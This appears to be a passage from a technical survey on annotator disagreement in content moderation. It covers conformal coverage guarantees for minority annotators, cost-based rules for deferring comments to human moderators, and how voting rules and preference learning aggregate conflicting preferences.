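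A made-up example shows where such jumps come from and whom they affect. The calibration cases and the new cases both have the earlier mix of 800 clear cases to 200 contested ones. On the clear cases, the model gives the agreed label a score of 0.99. On every contested case, the same 70% of people say A and the same 30% say B, and the model's scores of 0.7 and 0.3 match their votes.

Drawing one label per case gives about 60 scores of 0.3, 140 of 0.7 and 800 of 0.99. For a 90% target, the cut-off is the 100th lowest score, which is 0.7. For a 95% target, it is the 50th lowest, which is 0.3. With majority labels, no case is labelled B, so there are no scores of 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.7 for both targets.

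| Calibration labels | Target | Set on contested cases | Cases the system asks about | Coverage for a random person | Coverage for the majority | Coverage for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 90% | A | 0 | 94% | 100% | 80% |
| Sampled | 95% | A and B | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 90% | A | 0 | 94% | 100% | 80% |
| Majority | 95% | A | 0 | 94% | 100% | 80% |

With sampled labels and a 90% target, the system reaches 94% coverage. But coverage is only 80% for people who say B, because the set leaves out their answer on every contested case, and the system never asks anyone. If everyone wavered instead, each saying A on 70% of contested cases, coverage would be 94% for each person. The guarantee is the same in both situations, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the misses are spread evenly or always fall on the same people.

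With majority labels, a 95% target gives only 94% coverage for a random person. The dermatology data show the same kind of gap, but larger. Even with a 99% target, the system would still not ask, because the calibration labels never include a B.

With sampled labels, the system starts asking once the tolerated error falls to about 6%, which is the share of contested cases (20%) times the minority's share of the answers (30%). Raising the target from 93% to 94% therefore takes it from asking about none of the contested cases to asking about all 200. The switch also depends on the number of easy cases, on which everyone agrees. If another 1,000 of these were added to the calibration set, the 60 B labels would be only 3% of the total, and a system with a 95% target would stop asking about the 200 contested cases, even though neither those cases nor the people who disagree on them had changed.

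The result also depends on chance in the draws. At the 95% target, about one round of draws in twenty contains fewer than 50 Bs, and the system then asks no questions. Collecting ten labels per case makes this very unlikely. Surprisingly, a low target can make the system ask again. At 75%, the cut-off is 0.99 and the sets on contested cases are empty, so a system that acts only on sets of exactly one label hands over all 200.

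When the system asks, the set contains both A and B, but the guarantee doesn't determine which one the person chooses. If a member of the majority answers every time, the minority is no better off than before.

### Sets of vote shares

A prediction set that contains only A leaves out the 30% of people who say B. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can represent them. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) use conformal prediction to build credal sets of possible vote shares. They train a model to predict the shares, then measure how far its prediction is from the actual votes in each calibration case. For a 90% target, they choose a distance large enough to cover the error in about 90% of these cases. The credal set for a new case contains all the vote shares within that distance of the prediction.

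Suppose the distance is 0.15 and the model predicts that 70% of annotators would call a comment toxic. The credal set then runs from 55% to 85%. Under Yadav's costs, the system removes comments above 50%, so it would remove this one at any share in the set. If the model had predicted 60%, the set would run from 45% to 75%, and the right action would depend on whether the true share is above 50%.

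The credal set is guaranteed to contain the annotator distribution, meaning the share of annotators who choose each label, with at least the chosen probability. Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, with 500 items for calibration and 500 for testing, and average coverage met or exceeded the target. Most datasets have far fewer votes per item than ChaosNLI. When the shares come from a handful of votes, the guarantee applies to the shares that so few annotators would produce, not to those in the population they were drawn from.

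Javanmardi and colleagues can extend the coverage guarantee to the population if the developer knows how large the sampling noise is likely to be and widens the sets to match. They say that choosing this allowance is an open problem. In tests on artificial data, the sets usually covered the true shares without this allowance, even with one vote per case, because noisy votes lie further from the predictions, which increases the calibrated distance and widens the sets. This coverage is reassuring, but wider sets are less useful.

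A developer can also turn a credal set back into a set of labels. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* by choosing the smallest set of labels that has a probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. This set contains a randomly drawn label with a probability of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), because the credal set can miss the true distribution up to a fraction α of the time. If α and δ are both 0.05, the guaranteed probability is about 90%.

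In two of their examples, both dermatology cases, the credal set was so wide that it included both complete agreement on "medium risk" and a deep split between risk levels. A developer can't tell from such a set whether people disagree about the case or the model is uncertain about how they would vote. The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. If the model predicts votes well on easy cases and badly on contested ones, the easy cases keep the calibrated distance short, so the sets can miss the true vote shares mostly on the contested cases.

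### A separate guarantee for each group

The minority in the 1,000-case example would get 90% coverage if the guarantee applied to each group separately. To provide that guarantee, the developer calibrates once for each group, using only that group's labels. The minority's labels produce 200 scores of 0.3, so its cut-off at the 90% target is 0.3 and its set on contested cases contains both A and B. The majority's cut-off stays at 0.7. A platform that must make one decision for everybody can combine the two sets, as Walls and colleagues combined theirs. It then asks about all 200 contested cases, whereas the average guarantee led to no questions at the same target. Each further group can only add labels to the combined set, so a platform that protects many groups will ask more often.

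Average coverage can hide such shortfalls in real data too. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited predictions of how biological markers and test scores change in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Here conformal prediction gives a range of values instead of a set of labels. In 57 of 68 combinations of patient attribute, model and target, a standard method covered the highest-risk group less often than promised, although coverage over all patients was on target. For example, ranges calibrated on everyone covered only 83% of visits by patients with the most severe dementia ratings, against a target of 90%. The audit compared groups of patients, not annotators, so it is evidence that misses can concentrate on certain cases, but it doesn't measure how far a guarantee fails people who judge the same case differently.

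Separate calibration with a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases from every group, because with fewer there is no score low enough to serve as the cut-off. The minimum is 9 cases for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target. Calibrating a group on fewer cases than this can make its coverage worse. One of the groups in the audit was people with two copies of the gene variant APOE4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's. In one cohort, ranges calibrated separately for this group with a 95% target covered only 58% of visits, whereas ranges calibrated on everyone covered 96%. Zhong and colleagues raised the group's coverage to 93% by reusing calibration patients more efficiently and never letting a group's range become narrower than the general one. The resulting ranges were 1.6 times as wide as the general ones.

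Even 19 cases are very few. The cut-off is then the lowest of the 19 scores, so a single careless label can set it. One calibration set in ten would leave the group's true coverage below about 89%. The number of labels needed also multiplies when groups overlap. Five age bands, four ethnic groups and two sexes make 40 combinations, which need at least 760 labels in total.

Someone also has to name the groups in advance. Zhong and colleagues chose the high-risk groups before looking at the coverage, and they note that no method can promise coverage for every kind of case without further assumptions. But the minority in the example is the people who say B, and registration forms don't record which answer a person would give. Suppose the developer calibrates separately for men and women, and 30% of each say B. Coverage is then 94% for both groups, so the audit shows no problem, even though coverage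 for the people who say B is still 80%.

This problem is probably common, because demographic groups often predict votes poorly. Beliefs were better predictors in Sap and colleagues' studies, so groups based on beliefs might protect minorities better, but many people would object to a platform recording its users' beliefs. Developers could also group annotators by their votes on earlier cases, as long as they don't use the calibration labels to form the groups. That would work for annotators with a voting history, but most people whose comments a platform removes have never labelled anything.

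A software agent with one regular user is in a better position, because it can treat that user as a group of one and use their past answers as calibration labels. Nineteen answers are just enough for a 95% guarantee. The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the old ones and the user still wants the same things.

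## Disagreement and expected cost as separate reasons to defer

A platform might send a comment to a moderator because people disagree about it or because the automatic action has a high expected cost. Many deferral rules use one confidence score for both purposes, even though the comments people disagree about often don't qualify for deferral based on expected cost.

### An even split saves nothing

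Yadav assigns a cost of 5 to leaving up a harmful comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a review. If half of all annotators call a comment toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of 2.5 and removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review. Expected cost alone therefore gives the platform no reason to defer the comments that divide annotators most.

| Share who call it toxic | Chance that two random annotators disagree | Cheaper automatic action | Its expected cost | Saving from a review |
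|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | leave | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 17% (one sixth) | 28% | either | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 42% | remove | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | remove | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 42% | remove | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 18% | remove | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Annotators disagree equally about the comments at 30% and 70%, but a review saves 0.20 on the 30% comment and wastes 0.20 on the 70% comment. The saving is largest at one sixth, even though five out of six annotators agree there.

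This happens because the two mistakes have unequal costs. The saving from deferring always peaks at C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp), which is one half only if the costs are equal. Under Chow's rule they are equal, so with two labels the most contested comment also has the highest expected cost if decided automatically, and a single score can rank comments by both disagreement and expected cost.

### Two signals on 142,658 comments

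Yadav tested how well System One, a classifier that takes little compute, does each job on Civil Comments. Most comments on news sites are clearly harmless, so the test combined a random sample of about 25,000 with a sample of about 119,000 that had extra comments with vote shares between 20% and 80%.

For each comment, System One gave probabilities in answer to ten yes/no questions. One asked whether the comment was toxic. Six asked about particular kinds of toxicity, such as insults, threats and obscenity, and the other three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. Yadav took two deferral signals from the answers:

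- The model's own confidence is low when its probability of "toxic" is near 0.5.
- The spread over sub-questions is high when the model is undecided about several of the six kinds of toxicity. It is the average entropy of those six answers.

A comment counted as contested if it was in the quarter of comments with the most evenly divided votes. Yadav used AUROC to measure how well each signal identified these comments. AUROC is the chance that a random contested comment gets a higher score than a random uncontested one. An uninformative signal has an AUROC of 0.5.

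For cost, the system sent the highest-scoring comments to a person and decided the rest with the best single cut-off. The cost score is the area under a curve of expected cost against the share of comments decided automatically, so it covers both small and large review teams.

| How the system ranks comments for review | Finding contested comments (AUROC, higher is better) | Cost score (lower is better) |
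|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.457 | 0.504 |
| Spread over sub-questions | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| At random | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| With an oracle | – | 0.417 |

The model's confidence was slightly worse than chance at finding contested comments, while the confidence of a simple word-based classifier trained on the same dataset scored 0.70. System One isn't unusually inaccurate. On a sample of 56 comments, Yadav found no clear difference between its accuracy and that of 13 out of 14 leading language models, though the sample is too small to show that they are equally accurate.

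The ranking reverses when the measures are compared on expected cost. The spread over sub-questions, which was best at finding contested comments, lowered the cost almost no more than deferring at random. Confidence did better, but it achieved only about a third of the oracle's improvement over random deferral.

Yadav repeated the cost comparison with 15 sets of costs. Confidence won all 12 in which a missed harmful comment was at least three times as bad as a wrongful removal. The spread won the three in which it was twice as bad, which fits the formula above, since the most expensive comments then have a vote share of one third instead of one sixth. Users may well be nearer to that second case. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked social media users to rate a fictional platform's decisions, and a missed hateful post came out about 1.7 times as bad as a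 harmless post flagged as hateful. (Their discussion describes the order the other way round, but the ratings are clear.)

### Why confidence won on cost

The confidence rule wins on cost largely because System One is poorly calibrated and calls far too many comments toxic. When Yadav recalibrated its scores against the votes, a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of annotators calling the comment toxic. Removing such a comment has an expected cost of 0.76, so a review saves 0.26, not far below the maximum of 0.33. Deferring comments near 0.5 would be the wrong rule for these costs if the scores were calibrated, but it works here because the raw scores are too high by roughly the amount needed to compensate.

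Yadav checked this by reranking the comments with the recalibrated scores. Deferring those closest to one sixth gave the same cost score as before, 0.504. Deferring those closest to 0.5 gave 0.554, which is worse than random. A developer who repaired the calibration but kept the old rule would therefore lose all the benefit. With calibrated probabilities, it makes sense to rank comments by the lower expected cost of the two automatic actions, which is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p. That ranking scored 0.505.

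The same distortion may explain much of the model's failure to find contested comments. The comments it scored at 0.97 had an average toxic vote share of 49%. If many of them split people almost evenly, the model was most confident about comments that people disagreed on, and a search for scores near 0.5 would miss them. In that case, recalibration might recover part of the disagreement signal without any sub-questions. This needs a direct test, because the 49% average could also come from a mix of comments that nearly everyone called toxic and comments that hardly anyone did.

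### When the sub-questions fail

The spread worked only with suitable sub-questions. When Yadav used the questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets instead of the six kinds of toxicity, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.52. Having fewer questions doesn't explain the drop, since every set of three kinds of toxicity did better than these three questions. The Civil Comments annotators had also labelled the same six kinds, which probably gave the method an advantage on this dataset.

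The advantage also varied with the model and the sample. On 435 comments that several models had scored, the spread raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.61 for System One, a much smaller gain than on the full set, and from 0.58 to 0.66 for gpt-oss-120b, a general language model. For Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, the spread had a lower AUROC than the model's own confidence (0.68 against 0.75). Perspective was trained on Civil Comments, so its confidence may track that dataset's annotators better than it would track other people.

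Yadav then tried 7,599 comments from another collection, Measuring Hate Speech. System One still separated hateful comments from others fairly well (AUROC 0.81), but the spread identified contested comments no better than chance (0.52). A finer measure of annotator disagreement gave the same figure, so coarse labels don't explain the result. Yadav's explanation is that questions about kinds of toxicity don't match what people disagree about when they judge hate speech. That is plausible and fits the failure of the sarcasm questions, but nobody has yet shown that the spread would identify contested comments in this collection if the questions matched better. Until then, a developer can't assume that the 0.75 will hold on another platform.

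### Distance from a predicted crowd

A more direct approach is to predict how people would vote and compare the prediction with the classifier's output. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a main classifier on majority labels and a second model to estimate the crowd's votes. The classifier decides a case only if its probabilities are close enough to the estimated votes, and otherwise abstains.

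Suppose the second model predicts an even split on whether a comment is hateful, and the classifier gives a 95% probability that it is. The total variation distance is 0.45, so the system abstains, as it should on a contested comment. But if the classifier also predicts 50/50, the distance is zero and the system decides alone. And if the second model predicts a 95/5 vote while the classifier predicts 55/45, the distance is 0.40 and the system abstains, even though people are expected to agree. The distance measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the expected vote, not how divided people are. Khurana and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the classifier's prediction to the score, so that the system also abstains when the classifier is uncertain and people are divided.

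The second model needs many votes per item. For language inference, Khurana and colleagues could use ChaosNLI, which has 100. They knew of no hate speech dataset with more than five votes per comment, so they chose 24 people who had each labelled more than 2,000 comments, trained a small network to imitate each person, and combined the networks' predictions.

Crowd-Calibrator did best where there were many votes. On 312 ChaosNLI items, a classifier that had to be right 90% of the time could answer 36% of the items with Crowd-Calibrator, compared with 8% when it relied on its own confidence. On the main hate speech test, the two methods performed almost equally well. Crowd-Calibrator did better on three hate speech datasets that the models had not trained on, but Khurana and colleagues report results for the group of annotators that worked best on each dataset. A developer would have to choose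 the group in advance, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

In these tests, a decision is counted as correct if it matches a single reference label. The results show that the system abstains on many cases where the classifier would have predicted a different label, but not that it abstains on the cases people disagree about.

### Judges with different instructions

Researchers can also look for disagreement by creating it among models. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) made five judges from one language model by giving it separate instructions focused on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each judge decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote down its reasons. They then sorted 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset by whether at least four judges agreed and whether a text-comparison model rated the judges'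 reasons as similar.

| Judges' decisions | Judges' reasons | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Judges who identify the same things in a comment but reach opposite decisions are probably weighing values differently. Human annotators disagreed most about comments that split the judges this way. In one, the writer complains that unnamed people have "completely lost touch with reality" and are destroying what others built. All the judges identified the degrading language and the political context, but the harm and community judges decided to remove the comment and the free-expression and legal judges decided to keep it.

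The upper half of the table fits the idea less well. Wawer and Chudziak regard comments as candidates for automatic decisions when the judges agree for similar reasons, yet people disagreed more about these comments than about those on which the judges agreed for different reasons. With only 41 such comments, this may be chance. The judges also split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a platform that deferred whenever they split would send about three quarters of all comments to moderators.

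The four-way sorting reached an AUROC of 0.72 at identifying the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement, compared with 0.61 for a single judge's stated confidence. Much of that gain comes from using five judges. Counting their votes and ignoring their reasons gave 0.66, and measuring only how similar their reasons were gave 0.68, so the fairest estimate of what the sorting adds is 0.04 to 0.06. The advantage disappeared when all five judges had the same instructions, so the method depends on someone choosing the right five outlooks.

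The method needs five model responses per comment but no human votes, except on a small set used to tune the threshold at which reasons count as similar. It can't show why people disagree. For example, the complaint about unnamed people might divide annotators because they value political speech differently, or because they don't know who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak also warn that the written reasons may be rationalisations that had little to do with the decision.

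The judges' success on Measuring Hate Speech, where Yadav's sub-questions failed, is encouraging. But the two studies used different samples, models and measures of disagreement, so 0.72 and 0.52 cannot be compared directly.

Disagreement among models can also be informative when they all have the same instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 language models the same coding rules for 14 political science tasks. On the tasks where human coders were more reliable, the chance that two randomly drawn model answers differed was 7.5% for texts on which three human coders agreed and 25% for texts on which they didn't. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the vague rules for one task, agreement among the human coders (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were the three researchers, and writing the new rules may have brought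 their views closer together. Even so, a split among models can indicate bad guidelines, and fixing a bad guideline once is better than deferring every comment it affects.

Asking one model how people would vote looks less promising. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers predict the majority label better than they predict the share of people who disagree, and warned that they may overlook important disagreements.

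Neither Crowd-Calibrator nor the five judges has been given a cost test like Yadav's. Detecting contested comments better would not be enough to pass one, because even a perfect detector would first send the comments at 50% for review, and reviewing those saves nothing.

### Half the votes is not half a chance of error

All of these cost figures treat the vote share as the probability of harm, which Yadav calls a modelling choice. If five of ten annotators object to a joke because the annotators have different standards, there is no unknown fact that the platform has a 50% chance of getting wrong.

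Vote shares can also mislead when the question has a factual answer. Suppose a comment contains a coded threat, and only three of ten annotators know the code. The vote share is 30%, but the comment is almost certainly a threat. The expected cost of leaving it up is close to 5, whereas using the vote share as the probability gives 1.5.

Yadav replies that the figures are expected policy costs over the population of annotators, which are well defined even without an objective truth about the comment. Suppose 50 out of 100 people call the comment toxic. If the platform leaves it up, each of those 50 counts as a cost of 5, which averages 2.5 across all 100 people. If the platform removes it, each of the other 50 counts as a cost of 1, which averages 0.5. These are the same figures as before, but they now measure how much people object to a decision and no longer depend on a chance of error.

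Jigsaw, the Google sister company that collected and released the labels, intended a similar reading. It wanted models to predict how likely an individual is to find a comment toxic. If seven out of ten people call a comment toxic, the prediction might be 70%, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains. The definition of toxicity also fits this reading, because it depends on whether a comment would make someone leave the conversation.

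The reply works, but it makes the definition depend on who votes and what they know. According to TensorFlow's documentation of Civil Comments, annotators judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. The vote share therefore reflects how people judge a comment without its context, and regular readers of the thread might vote differently. The calculation also counts every objection equally, so thirty people who find a joke tasteless count ten times as much as three people whom it threatens.

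The 0.5 for a review also leaves out the cost of the moderator's decision. If costs measure how much people object, a moderator who removes the evenly split comment leaves the same 50 people objecting. The total cost is then 0.5 for the review plus 0.5 for the removal, twice the cost of removing the comment automatically. Deferral would not lower the total cost at any vote share, because the moderator has the same two actions to choose from as the system. It can lower the cost only if the moderator knows something that the system doesn't, such as the context of the thread, or if people mind a decision less when a person with authority has made it, which is the reason Yadav relies on.

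But if authority is what makes a review worthwhile, it should matter most on contested comments, and the cost rule has no term for that. A platform could add one by penalizing every automatic decision in proportion to the chance that two random annotators disagree. With a penalty of 0.4 times that chance, automatically removing an evenly split comment would cost 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the system would defer it. The range of vote shares in which the system defers would grow from 10–50% to about 9–68%. The system would still automatically remove a comment at 90%, at a cost of 0.17. The size of the penalty is a judgement about how much it matters that a person decides, and it can't be determined from votes on the comments.

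## Whose preferences set the threshold

That penalty is one of several numbers that somebody has to choose before a system can defer anything. People disagree about these numbers as well as about the comments. A platform that knew exactly how its users would vote on every comment would still have to decide whose numbers to apply to those votes.

### Five choices behind one threshold

| Choice | What it changes | Who usually makes it |
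|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit as annotators | The vote share, p | Whoever built the dataset, often another organisation |
| How to combine their votes | Which votes still count | The engineers who train the model |
| What each kind of error costs | Where the range for deferral lies | A policy team or a researcher |
| What an interruption costs | How wide that range is | Whoever pays the moderators or, for an agent, designs the product |
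| What error rate to aim for | How sure the system must be before it acts | An engineer, often by convention |

Developers often make the first choice by default. Gordon, Patel and colleagues note in *Jury Learning* (2022) that developers tend to reuse existing datasets, so they may not know that people they care about disagree with the labels. In the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, on average 74% of a comment's annotators were white.

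The second choice can undo the benefit of collecting individual votes. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three models on HateXplain and checked how often each agreed with an outvoted annotator on disputed posts. The model trained on majority labels agreed 29% of the time, and the model trained on soft labels agreed 31% of the time. The third model had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, but it also agreed only 31% of the time because it averaged those outputs before answering, which pooled the votes again.

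Yadav calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". An analysis still needs numbers for the costs, and changing one of them can move the threshold a long way. Yadav sets the cost of a missed harmful comment at 5, which gives a deferral range of p = 0.1–0.5. Lammerts and colleagues' survey of social media users suggested a cost of 1.7, which would shrink the range to 0.29–0.5. A comment at p = 0.2 would then stay up instead of going to a moderator.

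The weight given to interrupting someone matters just as much. If a review were weighted at 0.25 instead of 0.5, Yadav's range would grow to 0.05–0.75. A platform has good reason to count its moderators' time, which it pays for, but less reason to count the delay for a writer whose comment is waiting for review.

The target error rate also reflects a judgement about how bad errors and reviews are, though it looks more technical than the others. Under Chow's rule, a developer who wants the system to act only when it is 90% sure is treating a review as a tenth as bad as an error, and both kinds of error as equally bad. Someone who picks 90% because it is customary makes both judgements without noticing.

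### Two people with opposite costs

Suppose Person 1 has Yadav's costs (C_fn = 5, C_fp = 1) and Person 2 has the reverse (C_fn = 1, C_fp = 5). Both put the cost of a review at 0.5. Person 1 wants the system to defer when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. Person 2 wants it to defer when p is between 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.5 / 5 = 0.9. They agree about how likely each comment is to be harmful, yet their ranges meet only at 0.5.

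A platform could average their costs, which makes both errors cost 3. It would then defer between 0.5 / 3 = 0.167 and 1 − 0.5 / 3 = 0.833. This range covers two thirds of the scale, but each person wanted reviews on only two fifths of it.

| p | Person 1 wants | Person 2 wants | Averaged costs give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | leave | leave | leave |
| 0.12 | defer | leave | leave |
| 0.30 | defer | leave | defer |
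| 0.70 | remove | defer | defer |
| 0.88 | remove | defer | remove |
| 0.95 | remove | remove | remove |

The range widens because each person hardly minds one of the errors and would let the system risk it, whereas both errors are serious once their preferences are averaged. At p = 0.5, leaving the comment up gives Person 1 an expected loss of 2.5 and Person 2 an expected loss of 0.5, and removing it reverses these figures. The pair's total expected loss is 3 for either action, compared with 1 for a review. Each person would rather have their own way, but deferral works here as a compromise provided that both will accept the moderator's decision.

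At 0.12 and 0.88, however, one person wants a review and doesn't get it. Leaving up the comment at 0.12 has an expected loss of 0.6 for Person 1, slightly more than the loss from a review, but only 0.12 for Person 2.

### Rules for combining thresholds

The next table compares averaging with three other rules for setting the threshold, first for the original pair and then for a group with two people like Person 1 and one like Person 2.

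| Rule | Range for deferral, one of each | Range for deferral, two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Average the costs | 0.17–0.83 | 0.14–0.79 |
| Majority vote | No majority | 0.10–0.50 |
| Anyone can demand a review | 0.10–0.90 | 0.10–0.90 |
| Keep the largest individual cost as low as possible | 0.10–0.90 | 0.10–0.90 |

Because averaging takes account of how much each person minds, it gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Person 1 claimed costs of 9 and 0, the range would become 0.1–0.8, with both ends closer to what Person 1 wants. If Person 2 then exaggerated in the opposite direction, the range would become 0.11–0.89, and the platform would pay for even more reviews. Capping the costs people can state would limit this. With a cap of 5, Person 1 could only understate the cost of a wrongful removal, which would move the upper bound from 0.83 to 0.80.

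A majority vote removes most of this temptation, because it uses only the order in which each person ranks the three actions. The votes can't form a cycle in which each option loses to another, as votes among three options sometimes do. The worse of the two automatic actions always has an expected loss of at least C_fn × C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp), and a review is only ever worthwhile if its expected loss is lower than that. Anyone who ever wants a review therefore never ranks it last, and when nobody ranks it last, there is always an option that no other option beats in a pairwise vote.

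But the majority can impose a large loss for a small gain. At p = 0.6 in the group of three, removing the comment instead of reviewing it reduces the loss by 0.1 for each of the two people like Person 1, and increases Person 2's loss by 1.5. Defenders of majority rule can reply that people win some votes and lose others, which is fair when the losers change from case to case, but not when the same third of users loses on every comment that contains a reclaimed slur.

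Letting anyone demand a review protects Person 2 in that case. On a large platform, though, someone will always have an extreme view of how bad one error is compared with the other. A single user who thought a missed harmful comment 50 times as bad as a wrongful removal would want reviews from p = 0.01, and the moderators would soon have more comments than they could read. Requiring a tenth of users to ask for a review would still protect sizeable minorities, but whoever sets that fraction decides how large a minority must be to be protected.

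Protecting whoever would lose most gives the same range as the veto if a review causes everyone a loss of 0.5. The two rules differ when reviews hurt some people more than others. Suppose Person 2 writes comments for a living, and the delay raises their loss from a review to 2. Under the worst-off rule, the system then defers only between 0.4 and 0.6, but with a veto Person 1 could still hold up comments from 0.1. One objection is that the worst-off rule ignores everyone except the person with the largest loss, however small that person's group. A platform could instead compare average losses between groups, so that one unusual person couldn't decide the outcome. It would then have to choose the groups, which is the same difficulty as with separate coverage guarantees.

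Finally, the platform could give each user a separate threshold. This suits a software agent that handles one person's files, or a filter that hides comments from one reader. It can't settle whether a comment stays on a public page, because everyone sees the same page. The platform could hide the comment from only some readers, but that won't help the target of a threat if the people who might act on it can still read it. Separate thresholds also need a default for users who never change their settings.

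### Comparing one person's costs with another's

Averaging and protecting the worst-off both assume that a cost of 5 means the same for both people. Their choices can't show that it does, because a threshold depends only on the ratios between one person's costs. If Person 2 multiplied all three of their costs by ten, they would still want deferral between 0.5 and 0.9. But averaging these larger costs with Person 1's would move the joint range from 0.17–0.83 to 0.37–0.89.

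The example avoided this by fixing the cost of a review at 0.5 for both people, which makes a moderator's time the common unit. That assumes both people care equally about the time. Money could also be the unit, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

Such comparisons can still be meaningful. Most people would agree that a threat hurts its target more than a deleted joke hurts its writer, and policy writers can say so openly. But they are then judging how much other people mind, and should not present the result as a measurement.

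### The voting rule inside preference learning

A developer can apply a voting rule without ever choosing one. Chatbots learn part of their behaviour from comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. A model then learns a score for each response. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer response a to response b is

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u is the score. The formula has no term for the person who made the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the scores rank responses by their Borda count. This is the share of comparisons that a response wins, averaged over all the alternatives.

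One example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford to go.

The same thing can happen if a developer uses comparisons to teach a model when to defer. Suppose annotators compare the three moderation actions for a comment at p = 0.7. People like Person 1 prefer removal, then a review, then leaving it up. People like Person 2 prefer a review, then leaving it up, then removal. If 60% of annotators are like Person 1 and the rest are like Person 2, removal wins 60% of its comparisons. A review wins 40% of its comparisons against removal and all of its comparisons against leaving the comment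 up. That averages 70%, so a review gets the highest score.

| Share like Person 1 | Majority vote | Pooled comparisons | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | remove | defer | defer |
| 80% | remove | remove | defer |
| 90% | remove | remove | remove |

The pooled comparisons agree with the majority in one row and with the average cost in another, although nobody chose either rule. Their result can also change when the list of options changes. Suppose 70% of annotators are like Person 1, so removal comes first with 70% of its comparisons won, and a review comes second with 65%. The developer then adds a fourth option, hiding the comment behind a warning, which everyone ranks just below a review. Removal still wins 70% of its comparisons, but a review now wins 77% and comes first, even though no annotator has changed how they rank the original three options.

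Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the 60% row, people like Person 1 could claim that they would rather leave the comment up than have it reviewed. The share of comparisons that a review wins would fall from 70% to 40%, and removal would win with 60%. One annotator among thousands would gain little by doing this, but an organised group might gain more.

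Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons show which option people prefer but not by how much. They also prove that the scores do put the options in the right order if the differences between people follow the same pattern for every option and are not too oddly distributed. The risk of a wrong order is therefore greatest when people differ much more about some options than about others, as they do here about removal.

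Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons that mixed two instructions, to prefer helpful responses and to prefer harmless ones. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that judged each response by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, and was almost as accurate at recognising helpful responses (66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model). Using the low end resembles protecting the worst-off, so the result is encouraging for that rule. But the test combined two instructions, not the preferences of two groups of people with different values.

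The responses annotators compare also matter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading language models. It argues that such similar responses can't reveal how people's values differ, and recommends deliberately generating more varied ones. Similarly, if an agent deletes a file without asking in both options shown to annotators, their choices can't show the developer how many of them wanted the agent to ask, even if the group is large and varied.

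### Choosing the panel

Gordon and colleagues make the choice of people explicit. Their system learns from 107,620 comments, each labelled by five of 17,280 annotators, and predicts how every annotator would rate a new comment. The operator then sets the makeup of a 12-seat jury, for example by reserving six seats for women or four for Black annotators. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

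How the operator allocates seats can matter as much as which costs it chooses. In the earlier example, 75% of outsiders and 25% of community members call a comment with a reclaimed slur toxic. If nine in ten annotators are outsiders, 70% of the votes are for "toxic", and the platform removes the comment under Yadav's costs. If the operator gives community members seven of the 12 seats, the expected share drops to 46% and the comment goes to a moderator, even though the annotators' views and the costs are unchanged.

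Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each design a jury, and analysed 16 of the results. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original pool of annotators. On average, they reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The reversals were mostly on divisive comments, where two random annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments.

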